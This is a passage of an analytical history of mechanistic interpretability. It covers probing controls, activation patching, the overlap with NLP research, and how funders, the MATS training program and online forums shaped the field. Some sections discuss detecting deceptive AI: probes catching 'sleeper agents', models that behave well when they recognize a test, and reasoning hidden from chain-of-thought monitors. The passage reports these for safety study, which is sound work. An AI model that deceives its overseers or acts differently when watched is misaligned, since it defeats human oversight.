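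### What partial understanding can do

Olah told 80,000 Hours that interpretability could help even if researchers couldn't understand a whole model. They might still understand the part that handles social reasoning and tell whether the model was being manipulative. If that was too hard, they might catch some problems some of the time, which would help people judge how common such problems were becoming as models grew more powerful.

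Nanda once believed that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he called this reasoning "an isolated demand for rigor", because it held behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. He expected neither to be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, though he thought large numbers of AI researchers might change this. He still wanted to use both because they might fail in different cases.

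Suppose a behavioral test misses 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 6% of deceptive models get past both. But if the probe also misses every model that the test misses, 20% still get through and the probe adds nothing. A crude probe can be valuable if its misses are unrelated to the behavioral test's, which is why Amodei wanted to keep interpretability out of training.

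Partial tools can also improve a behavioral test. A model may behave well because it recognizes the test, so a researcher can use a steering vector to weaken that recognition and see whether the behavior changes. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

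This reply preserves the case for interpretability but weakens its conclusion. If partial understanding is enough, looking inside is one useful safeguard among several, and some of the others take less work. Segerie thought those would usually be the better choice. In 2023 he expected models to do their dangerous planning in written English, which people could monitor more easily than activations. That alternative now looks weaker, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This strengthens the case for reading activations, but monitoring them for particular kinds of misbehavior doesn't require a complete explanation of the network.

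### Safety and curiosity as motives

Olah had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* before the circuits research, and there is little reason to doubt that he believed the safety argument. He also had other motives. He told 80,000 Hours that a future in which people were safe but didn't understand the world around them would be "kind of sad", and that he found the idea of a microscope AI beautiful even though it would probably be less competitive. Commenting on Hubinger's post, he credited many of his ideas to a circle of researchers around the journal Distill and noted that not all of them shared his views on safety. Some of them evidently found the research worthwhile without the safety argument.

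One entry in Nanda's list asked whether interpretability needed a theory of impact at all, since understanding black boxes was almost certain to help. He later wrote that he went back and forth between thinking about impact and "just trying to do good science". But he also publicly gave up his belief in reliable detection, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) he and his team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. He would have had less reason to do either if safety had been only a cover for his curiosity.

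Some newcomers were interested in interpretability before they had a safety argument for it. Segerie recalled that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to "recycle" it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". By his count, 14 of the 16 final projects at one AI safety training program in June 2023 were on interpretability. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) reports that many researchers at a workshop that summer were already excited about the subject, and describes an exercise to help them work out what they were aiming for and why. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggested that the field attracts "neats", mathematically inclined people who want complete explanations. Their suggestion is weaker evidence than Segerie's admission about himself, because they are critics of the field.

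Ngo defended starting with the science. He wrote that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses, and that breakthroughs open up possibilities no one can foresee. This is a good reason to fund interpretability as basic research, but it doesn't show that interpretability should come before other safety work when time is short. Ngo also agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

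Potts separated the two motives most directly. He called interpretability one of his favorite research areas and thought it important for AI, linguistics and cognitive science. He was optimistic that it would eventually make AI safer, but he had no success story to cite, and he advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

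## Two communities studying the same language models

Potts works in natural language processing (NLP), where researchers had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. The mechanistic community began studying them in 2021. Its first series of Circuits articles, on image networks, ended that April. In December, Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, started a series on transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models.

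A transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. The new series became known for induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) gives the example of a text that mentions James Bond and later repeats "James". At the word "Bond", one head records that the previous token was "James". When the model reaches the second "James", a head in a later layer finds the token with that record, "Bond", and makes it more likely as the next word.

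Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from NLP, acknowledge in their history that this was an advance. NLP researchers had described single heads with predictable behavior, while the Anthropic group explained how a pair of heads worked together. But they argue that mechanistic work on language was otherwise "a direct continuation of the existing field", and that the newcomers began it without engaging with that field. If they are right, a technical difference could explain why mechanistic research was separate from work on saliency maps, but not why it was separate from NLP interpretability.

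### Language-model analysis before 2021

The early NLP studies looked mainly at recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Researchers trained probes on the activations of these networks to find out what the networks had learned about grammar. The field grew as transformers became the dominant models in NLP and more people wanted to know how they worked.

Attention offered a new kind of evidence. Each attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can see, and a map of those weights seems to show which words the model used. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, researchers found that attention often followed syntax. By 2019 researchers were arguing about whether such maps explain a model's output, partly because they disagreed on whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model's computation. Wiegreffe joined that argument as co-author of "Attention is not not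 Explanation".

Other researchers looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment, syntax or bias. Critics replied that nobody could reduce a large model to the sum of its neurons, and that many neurons were polysemantic. Some NLP researchers were also running experiments on activations by 2018, when one group used a probe to work out how to change a network's activations, then measured the effect on subject-verb agreement.

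This work got its own meeting in 2018 with the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the association gave interpretability a track at its main conference. Machine-learning researchers in general paid less attention to language. In Saphra's analysis of ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer-vision conference as to any ACL conference. Researchers who came from computer vision, or from outside machine learning, could easily have missed a field that published mostly with the ACL.

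### What a probe has learned

The main controversy in the older field was about probes. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs by reading a model's activations, the model may have learned to distinguish them. But the activations also encode which word the model is reading, so a powerful probe could simply memorize that "dog" is a noun. Some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

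Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Hewitt later worked with Kim on new words for machine concepts. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. They then trained one probe on the real labels and another of the same design on the random ones, and defined selectivity as the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. When selectivity is low, the probe may have learned the task itself rather than relied on grammatical information in the model's representations.

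They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using linear probes and probes that were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On the real labels, the two probes of the first layer look equally good, but the results on the random labels show that the neural network could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. The test also complicates comparisons between layers. Accuracy is slightly higher on the first layer, but this may be because a word's identity seems easier to get from that layer.

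Other NLP researchers agreed that probes needed controls but criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives each word a single label, while in the real task a word such as "walk" can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore lacks the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the probe read a model with random weights, so the score depended on the model as well as on the probe's power to memorize, which was all it was supposed to measure. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still used control tasks despite these objections.

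Much the same dispute arose again over sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on models with random weights, seven years after NLP researchers had compared probes on trained and random networks. Both groups wanted to know whether the structure they had found was in the model or came from the tool. The details differ because an autoencoder has no labels to memorize, but anyone who knew the probing literature had reason to ask for a random baseline as soon as autoencoders became popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly point out that researchers were proposing in 2024 to check autoencoder features by intervening on the model, as others had done with probes since 2018.

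### Activation patching and where it came from

Both communities use activation patching, so its history is a good test of whether they had different methods. The technique runs a model on two inputs, moves one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. The toy network that files messages can show how it works:

1. Run the network on "rain" and save the activations, 0.6 for Neuron 1 and 0.8 for Neuron 2.
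2. Run it on "invoice", which goes to Accounts.
3. Run it on "invoice" again, but overwrite one neuron with its saved value from "rain" and let the calculation continue.
4. See whether the message changes folders, then do the same with the other neuron.

| Run on "invoice" | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Accounts | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 from "rain" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
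| Neuron 2 from "rain" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only patching Neuron 1 moves the message to Weather, so that neuron carries the difference between "rain" and "invoice". The result depends on which two inputs the researcher compares. If the second message is "goal" instead, patching Neuron 1 leaves it in Sport and patching Neuron 2 moves it to Weather, so it would be a mistake to call Neuron 1 the Weather neuron.

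Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this technique to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

(13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14 ≈ 92.6

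To measure how much of the bias passed through a particular neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it would have had for "man". They called the resulting change the indirect effect, and others call this method activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they did the reverse, changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". Much of the bias passed through relatively few neurons and attention heads.

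Vig and colleagues had borrowed the framework from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness, doctors want to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. They can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run the same sentence through a model as often as necessary.

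Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Potts also used the technique in a 2020 BlackboxNLP workshop paper. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used a version called causal tracing to find where a model stores facts. Researchers add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restore saved activations to see which ones bring the answer back. The paper also introduced ROME, a method for editing a fact so that, for example, the model places the tower in Rome. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as "essentially causal mediation analysis", the framework that Vig and colleagues had used.

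Nanda's guide nevertheless credited activation patching to the ROME paper, and it listed ROME itself under "Non-MI Techniques", along with probes, saliency maps and TCAV. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it is odd to count patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which was built on it. The ROME paper presented its successful edits as evidence of understanding how the model stores facts, which weakens the possible defense that patching helps researchers understand a model while ROME changes one.

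The mistake looks more like ignorance than rivalry. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-authored both the 2020 gender-bias paper and the ROME paper, so Nanda had credited an NLP interpretability researcher, but for the wrong paper. Nanda also warned readers that he was biased and knew mechanistic interpretability much better than he knew the wider field.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

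If methods don't separate the communities, it is unclear what "mechanistic" refers to. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it explains a network through causal mechanisms inside it.
- In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals is mechanistic, including its weights or activations.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word covers whatever the mechanistic community produces. A paper belongs if its lead authors entered interpretability through that community or the associated AI alignment community.
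- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on interpretability in AI, especially on language models.

Three papers show how the meanings come apart:

| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang, on probes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues, on gender bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

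The gender-bias paper and the induction-heads paper differ only in the narrow cultural sense. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, said in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

A stricter technical definition of "mechanistic" wouldn't restore the boundary. Some researchers want to reserve the word for explanations that trace a complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this would exclude induction heads, because the explanation of them leaves out how the model recognizes that a text is repeating itself. But Nanda gives induction heads as an example of a complete path. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, notes that mechanistic researchers often define their field as reverse-engineering without requiring a chain of causes.

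### The complaints of 2023

Mechanistic researchers at first shared most of their work online, but in 2023 they began to publish more at academic conferences, and NLP researchers noticed that they weren't citing relevant earlier work. Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in a post on autoencoders had already been published, and that the failure to mention earlier work was "not atypical". Belinkov welcomed a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations as important, but complained that it ignored about five years of research on the subject.

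The authors Belinkov named included Dan Hendrycks, who later called the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided. The complaint therefore applied to safety researchers more widely, not only to people who studied circuits.

These posts came from people who felt overlooked, but anyone can check the dates of the papers. At a BlackboxNLP panel on mechanistic interpretability in December 2023, Nanda conceded that his own community's new interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to NLP venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe said in a 2024 talk that mechanistic researchers still rarely came, despite invitations.

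The ACL had made its own conferences less attractive by restricting when authors could post and publicize papers under review. Michael Saxon, one of the complainants, blamed such policies for driving young researchers away. The association had changed the rules by 2024. The communities also misread each other. Mechanistic researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from their online forums because they weren't interested, but many NLP researchers didn't know the forums existed.

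Nanda's guide best explains why the mechanistic community thought of itself as separate. He suggested that its members more often studied one model on one task until they fully understood it, though he called this description fuzzy and far from universal. He wrote that the field "mostly feels distinct to me", and mentioned its culture, research taste and the kinds of evidence people cared about. He was also recruiting for the community he described. He had recently left Anthropic when he wrote the guide, and the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field.

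A difference in evidence would be a serious reason for a boundary between the two communities, as it was for the laboratories Knorr Cetina studied. For Nanda, the gold standard was reading an algorithm directly from the weights. He considered interventions such as patching a bit less rigorous but easier to use on real models. But he also described how researchers had found the best-known circuit of 2022, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They relied mainly on activation patching and a variant of it. So by the time Nanda wrote, leading mechanistic work on language used a kind of evidence that NLP researchers had introduced two years earlier.

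### Why NLP researchers adopted the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe ask, "Who wouldn't want to work on mechanistic interpretability?" and note that students need advisors, grants are available and there is free pizza. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported in 2024 that people about to start a PhD overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability when he asked which area excited them most. A professor who had studied language models for years could attract those students by using the term. Many NLP researchers also used it to show that they were following the new work. Nanda was pleased to see people outside his circle adopt it.

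Gieryn's anatomists kept the phrenologists out of science, but mechanistic interpretability was open to NLP researchers, and its workshops invited many of them to speak. To reach the new field's audience, however, they had to call their work "mechanistic interpretability", even where it was older than the field's own work.

The meaning of "mechanistic" widened as NLP researchers joined. Kowalska (2025) includes the analysis of representations, causal tests, and the visualization of patterns in a network. Barez and colleagues observed in November 2026 that scattered communities had "increasingly converged under this term". Their co-authors include Saphra and several other researchers known for NLP interpretability. They also apply the term to earlier studies of neural networks by Hinton in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman in 1991. They try to limit it by requiring evidence from interventions, but their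 survey also covers methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data, which they admit don't meet the requirement. They now use "ambitious interpretability" for the attempt to understand a network completely, which is close to what Olah's group originally meant by "mechanistic".

Nanda's usage changed too. His guide had listed probing as non-mechanistic, but by the time he told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his mind in favor of probes, he was running a mechanistic interpretability team that used them.

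### What the newcomers cost and what they brought

Nobody has measured how much work the mechanistic community duplicated, but there are clear examples besides patching and probes. NLP researchers extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, a year before AI safety researchers published a similar method. NLP researchers had also been using sparse codes to make word representations easier to interpret since at least 2018.

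Some of this repetition was useful, because a finding is more credible when two groups reach it independently, provided that someone notices and compares the results. Overlooking earlier warnings had no such benefit. A researcher who doesn't know that probes once did well on random representations may spend months interpreting features before checking whether a random model would produce them too. The newcomers' tutorials made this more likely, because many began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

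The newcomers also brought many people into the field. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That count makes sense only if "the field" has its narrow cultural meaning, since BlackboxNLP was already well attended in 2018. Interest in language models was also rising everywhere, so interpretability would probably have grown anyway. But Rush's students asked for mechanistic interpretability by name, and Nanda had written free guides and software for beginners. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had reason to resent the newcomers, credit them with making the whole field popular.

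The benefit of the attention probably outweighed the effort wasted on duplicated work, especially for NLP researchers who had once struggled to find an audience. But the newcomers could have attracted just as many people while citing the older papers, and beginners would then have learned about the random baselines along with the new methods.

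## Grants, training programs and online forums

Donors who worried about dangerous AI paid some of those beginners to learn mechanistic interpretability. The most prominent was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with their money and careers. If donors shaped the field, the questions they wanted answered should appear first in their calls for proposals, and later in grants, trainees' projects, publications and jobs.

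### The call of 2021

Beckstead and Bergal ran a request for proposals at Open Philanthropy in 2021, offering up to $1 million per project for up to two years, with a deadline of January 10, 2022. Interpretability was one of four research directions, alongside measuring risks, making better use of human feedback, and building truthful AI. Applicants had to explain how their project would help prevent certain failures of training, or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI would take control of the future from humanity. Beckstead and Bergal advised them to spend most of the proposal on the research itself, but promised to examine this explanation critically.

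Olah (2021), a researcher, wrote the interpretability part, which asked for progress toward reverse-engineering trained networks so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. He compared the task to ordinary software engineering, where people read a program's code as well as test it. He expected most of the work to resemble Circuits, though he was open to other ideas. The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. He estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, far more than in any other network.

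Two of the three directions Olah suggested were finding more features and circuits, and finding the larger structures that he hoped would make big models manageable. In the early layers of image networks, many neurons are rotated or resized copies of one another, and recognizing this had made some circuits up to 50 times simpler. He imagined that the part of a language model that handled social reasoning might be only 0.1% of the whole.

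The third direction was to deal with polysemantic neurons. An auditor who finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron will suspect bias. But if the first neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the second to cars and waterfalls, the auditor can't tell what the connection means. Olah used bias as a stand-in for "a much broader class of safety concerns" because researchers could already study it. The call therefore included discrimination, one of the problems that had drawn people to interpretability before 2020, mainly as practice for finding other problems.

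### Where the money went

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the total for all four directions at $14,459,002, later raised to $15,700,072. The later list names 23 recipients, five of them under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. All five worked at universities, and Fong was known for research on saliency maps, so Olah's call brought money to the kind of work he had wanted to distinguish himself from.

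Bau, at Northeastern University, went on to receive three more grants:

- Open Philanthropy gave $562,128 over two years in November 2022 for research on interpreting large language models.
- Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records $116,072 in September 2023 to employ Sam Marks in Bau's laboratory.
- Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records another $1,095,017 over two years.

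That is about $1.8 million on top of Bau's share of the 2022 funding. Open Philanthropy also gave Harvard $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal models of the user and of themselves.

Some researchers went through every step. Marks had moved to Anthropic by early 2026 and was himself mentoring newcomers on the oversight and control of AI. Monte MacDiarmid, one of the individuals on the original 2022 list, also went to Anthropic and led the study in which simple probes caught "sleeper agents". In its next call, in 2025, Open Philanthropy cited that study as work for applicants to build on.

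### The call of 2025

In its much larger *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading of model transparency. It starred its favorite areas, and the only one starred among those seven was the use of "white-box" techniques, which look inside a model, for practical tasks such as steering the model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Open Philanthropy explained that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited and that it had seldom outperformed methods that don't look inside the model.

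In 2021 Olah treated understanding a network as the milestone. In 2025 Open Philanthropy required applicants for the starred area to compare their method with the best one that used only a model's inputs and outputs. *TAIS RFP* (2025), its detailed guide for applicants, gives the example of steering with autoencoder features to reduce bias, which had worked no better than a good prompt. Applicants seeking money to look for features had to name the weakness of sparse autoencoders they would address. Open Philanthropy preferred substantially new methods to small improvements on established scores.

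The guide also recommends checking probes with random labels and with a randomized model, and cites Hewitt and Liang for the idea. NLP researchers had complained in 2023 that newcomers ignored such work, but in 2025 a major funder of those newcomers was teaching it to them.

Open Philanthropy changed its wording in response to evidence, citing experiments in which white-box methods had performed worse than simpler ones. But its staff admitted that their list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". They asked readers of the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety researchers, to comment on their priorities, as they had with a draft of the 2021 call. Those readers knew the subject well, but many already shared the funder's view of which problems mattered.

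The people who write the calls also come from the field. Jake Mendel, a program officer at Coefficient Giving, was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, a safety nonprofit. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, trainees who work with him and his colleagues may write a section of a future call.

### The training program

MATS, which originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs newcomers with senior researchers for about ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. It chooses the mentors, who then choose their fellows. In its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, MATS said that the number of places depended on its funding, which was "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program". Donors who favored certain mentors could therefore influence what newcomers studied without requesting particular topics. The donors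 that winter included Open Philanthropy and Tristan Hume, who had worked on superposition at Anthropic.

That winter MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants. The first day of its two-day closing symposium was entirely about interpretability. Nanda alone had ten fellows. He asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress, so the people he picked had usually taught themselves some of the subject before they received any funding.

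MATS judged that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and said it would cut the share. It had about 60 fellows in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, and it worried about steering the field unintentionally. The figures since then come from different counts:

| Program | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20% | Projects on mechanistic interpretability |
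| Winter 2023–24 | 37% | Talks on mechanistic interpretability |
| Winter 2023–24 | 52% | Talks on any interpretability |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | Fellows' research on any interpretability |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | 35% | Fellows' research on any interpretability |
| Around January 2026 | 26% | The program's research on any interpretability |
| Summer 2026 | 24% | Empirical research groups, leaving out Nanda's |

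The first figure is from MATS's *Summer 2023*. The January 2026 figure is from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the measures differ, but interpretability clearly went from dominating the program to being one of several large topics.

In 2024 interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and potential mentors. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) reports that 604 people applied to the eight interpretability groups in summer 2026. Mentors shortlisted 6.8% of them for possible offers, compared with 8.6% of those who applied to test models for dangerous capabilities and 9.4% of those who applied to work on control and oversight. An applicant's mathematics score was the best predictor of whether interpretability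 mentors would want them, but it hardly mattered to mentors who tested for dangerous capabilities. This fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark that the field attracts mathematically inclined people, though it could also be that the mentors select them.

Interpretability's share therefore fell because of decisions within MATS. Kidd said the balance of topics depends mainly on ratings from a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and organization leaders. MATS announced in 2024 that it planned to cut interpretability, before Open Philanthropy published its more skeptical call, so the wording of that call can't have prompted the plan.

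Commenters on the retrospective argued about this influence. One, who worked in AI policy, pointed out that MATS selects both the mentors and the fellows, so the fellows' interests partly reflect the program's choices. This commenter thought MATS favored interpretability too much and policy too little. Kidd replied that MATS had approached seven policy and strategy researchers for summer 2023 and only one was interested, and that the shortage was of mentors, not money. Another commenter thought that donors had favored the kind of research that large AI companies do, and that this would influence who applied.

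### Learning to write for a funder

After the main program, fellows could apply for money to continue. The Long-Term Future Fund, another donor connected to effective altruism, received applications from 42 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 and funded 30 of them.

MATS had prepared its fellows to apply to the fund by having each write a research plan, an assignment designed around the fund's application form. Former fellows graded the plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for the danger the fellow had identified, 40 for the account of how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work. A plan with an excellent experiment but no safety argument could get at most 40. At the start of the program, 69% of fellows lacked confidence about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident.

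Having to explain how a project reduces a danger may have changed what people studied, since someone who notices that a project doesn't may choose another. It may also have taught people to describe projects they already liked in terms funders would accept. Either could lead to the same safety argument, so the arguments in funded proposals are poor evidence of why researchers chose the work.

### Publishing on forums

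Many fellows and mentors published their work on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rational thinking, or on the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. Posts there included Hubinger's account of Olah's views, Nanda's list of arguments for interpretability and Segerie's attack on those arguments. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but even people who work in AI alignment must earn existing members' trust before joining, usually by posting good work on LessWrong.

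MATS's *Summer 2022* lists two projects that show the range of the program's work. *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a forum post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, described peculiar tokens that made GPT models evade questions or insult the user. Rumbelow later became a MATS mentor. *A Toy Model of Universality*, which became a conference paper, tested the third claim of "Zoom In", that different networks learn similar features and circuits, on small networks trained on problems from a branch of algebra. The evidence was mixed. The networks drew on the same family of circuits, but which ones a particular network learned was arbitrary. Within about two years, a newcomer had tested Olah's 2020 speculation and was free to report that it was only partly right.

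The main argument for forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the AI publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Journals and conferences also lack good reviewers. So many reviewers were having ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a statement condemning the practice.

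Some researchers wondered whether to publish at all. In a 2023 forum post, Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered the danger that understanding networks better would help engineers build more powerful ones before anyone could make them safe. They concluded that no single rule suits every case, but thought researchers should first show a few trusted people any work that could help capabilities more than safety, and publish the rest widely. However, outsiders can't check results they haven't seen, and the trusted few are likely to know one another already.

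Safety researchers outside universities often had reasons other than danger for not publishing in the usual places. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers why they didn't, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy. Not publishing also hurt newcomers. At the end of the winter program, more than 60% of MATS fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

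### The charge of insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticizes this system. Safety researchers train, find funding and publish within a small community, most of it in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends or partners. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer warned that a few ideas can dominate such a community because its members keep hearing them from one another. Its example was the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which Hendrycks attributed to the views of "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

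Defenders can answer that the community was small because few others wanted to join. Krueger recalled that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A researcher who can't get a fair hearing at a conference has good reason to publish elsewhere, and people who know each other can exchange results and find collaborators quickly.

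Forum members were also good at disagreeing with one another, as the long replies to Segerie show. But they could only correct one another about things that at least one of them knew. Reviewers from NLP might have told them about the older research on probes, which is a better argument for outside review than the general worry about groupthink.

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied the wider AI safety community more systematically, treating it as an epistemic culture, the term Knorr Cetina had used for laboratories. Ahmed presented the research in a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They analyzed four places where the community makes and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. They concluded that people interested in effective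 altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into a single community, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read the forums, follow their career advice into an AI company, and then write research that later students read.

That is close to the path Marks and MacDiarmid took, and the study explains why members could influence debates about AI from inside companies, universities and policy organizations at once. It is less useful for deciding whether the community changed interpretability, because Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and had no group of similar researchers outside it for comparison. Recruiting and training its own researchers also doesn't by itself show that a community asks bad questions, since universities recruit students,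 teach them what counts as a good question and hire them too.

### Other paymasters

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also paid for interpretability, but its aim was to help users of AI systems understand them, trust them when appropriate, and manage them. Its explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that generated explanations of their own behavior, either for analysts working with data or for people supervising autonomous machines, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. The teams tested the explanations on thousands of people.

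The program's managers reported in 2021 that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and helped most when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading an explanation could also make people do worse.

If DARPA and Olah had both funded research on the toy network that files messages, DARPA's researchers would have tested whether an explanation helped a clerk notice the message misfiled under Weather. Researchers answering Olah's call would have tried to trace the mistake to the shared neurons, whether or not a clerk could follow their account. Each group would have learned something the other missed, because they were funded to answer different questions.

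A funder's purpose doesn't always determine what researchers do with the money. DARPA's explainable AI program helped pay for *GAN Dissection* (2018), in which a team led by Bau removed trees from generated images by ablating neurons. This work is close to what people later called mechanistic interpretability.

The US National Science Foundation has supported similar research for reasons that don't depend on AI taking over. NSF gave Northeastern $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large language models, which few universities could do alone. It justified the grant by the need to understand how such models work and affect society. NSF money also supports *Understanding User Experiences with Mechanistic Interpretability*, for which Bell, Lincroft and colleagues (2025) interviewed researchers about their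 difficulties with mechanistic methods. The users in that study are other scientists, unlike DARPA's users, who had to act on an AI's output.

Governments have since moved closer to the safety argument. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness. Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus and one of Nanda's former fellows, became head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Private donors have also moved closer. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behavior in AI models. The whole call was about deception, whereas five years earlier Olah had mentioned a model that deliberately behaves well during training as the extreme case of a broader problem.

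### Whether the money changed the questions

Senior researchers mostly received money for questions they already had. Olah's group published "Zoom In" in March 2020, more than a year before he wrote the call, and companies paid for the research. Bau had studied the insides of networks for years before Open Philanthropy funded him. Wattenberg had helped develop TCAV. His later grant was for a question closer to safety, since a model that deceives its user needs some idea of what the user believes. But almost everyone in the field was turning to language models by then, and he may have wanted to study that question anyway.

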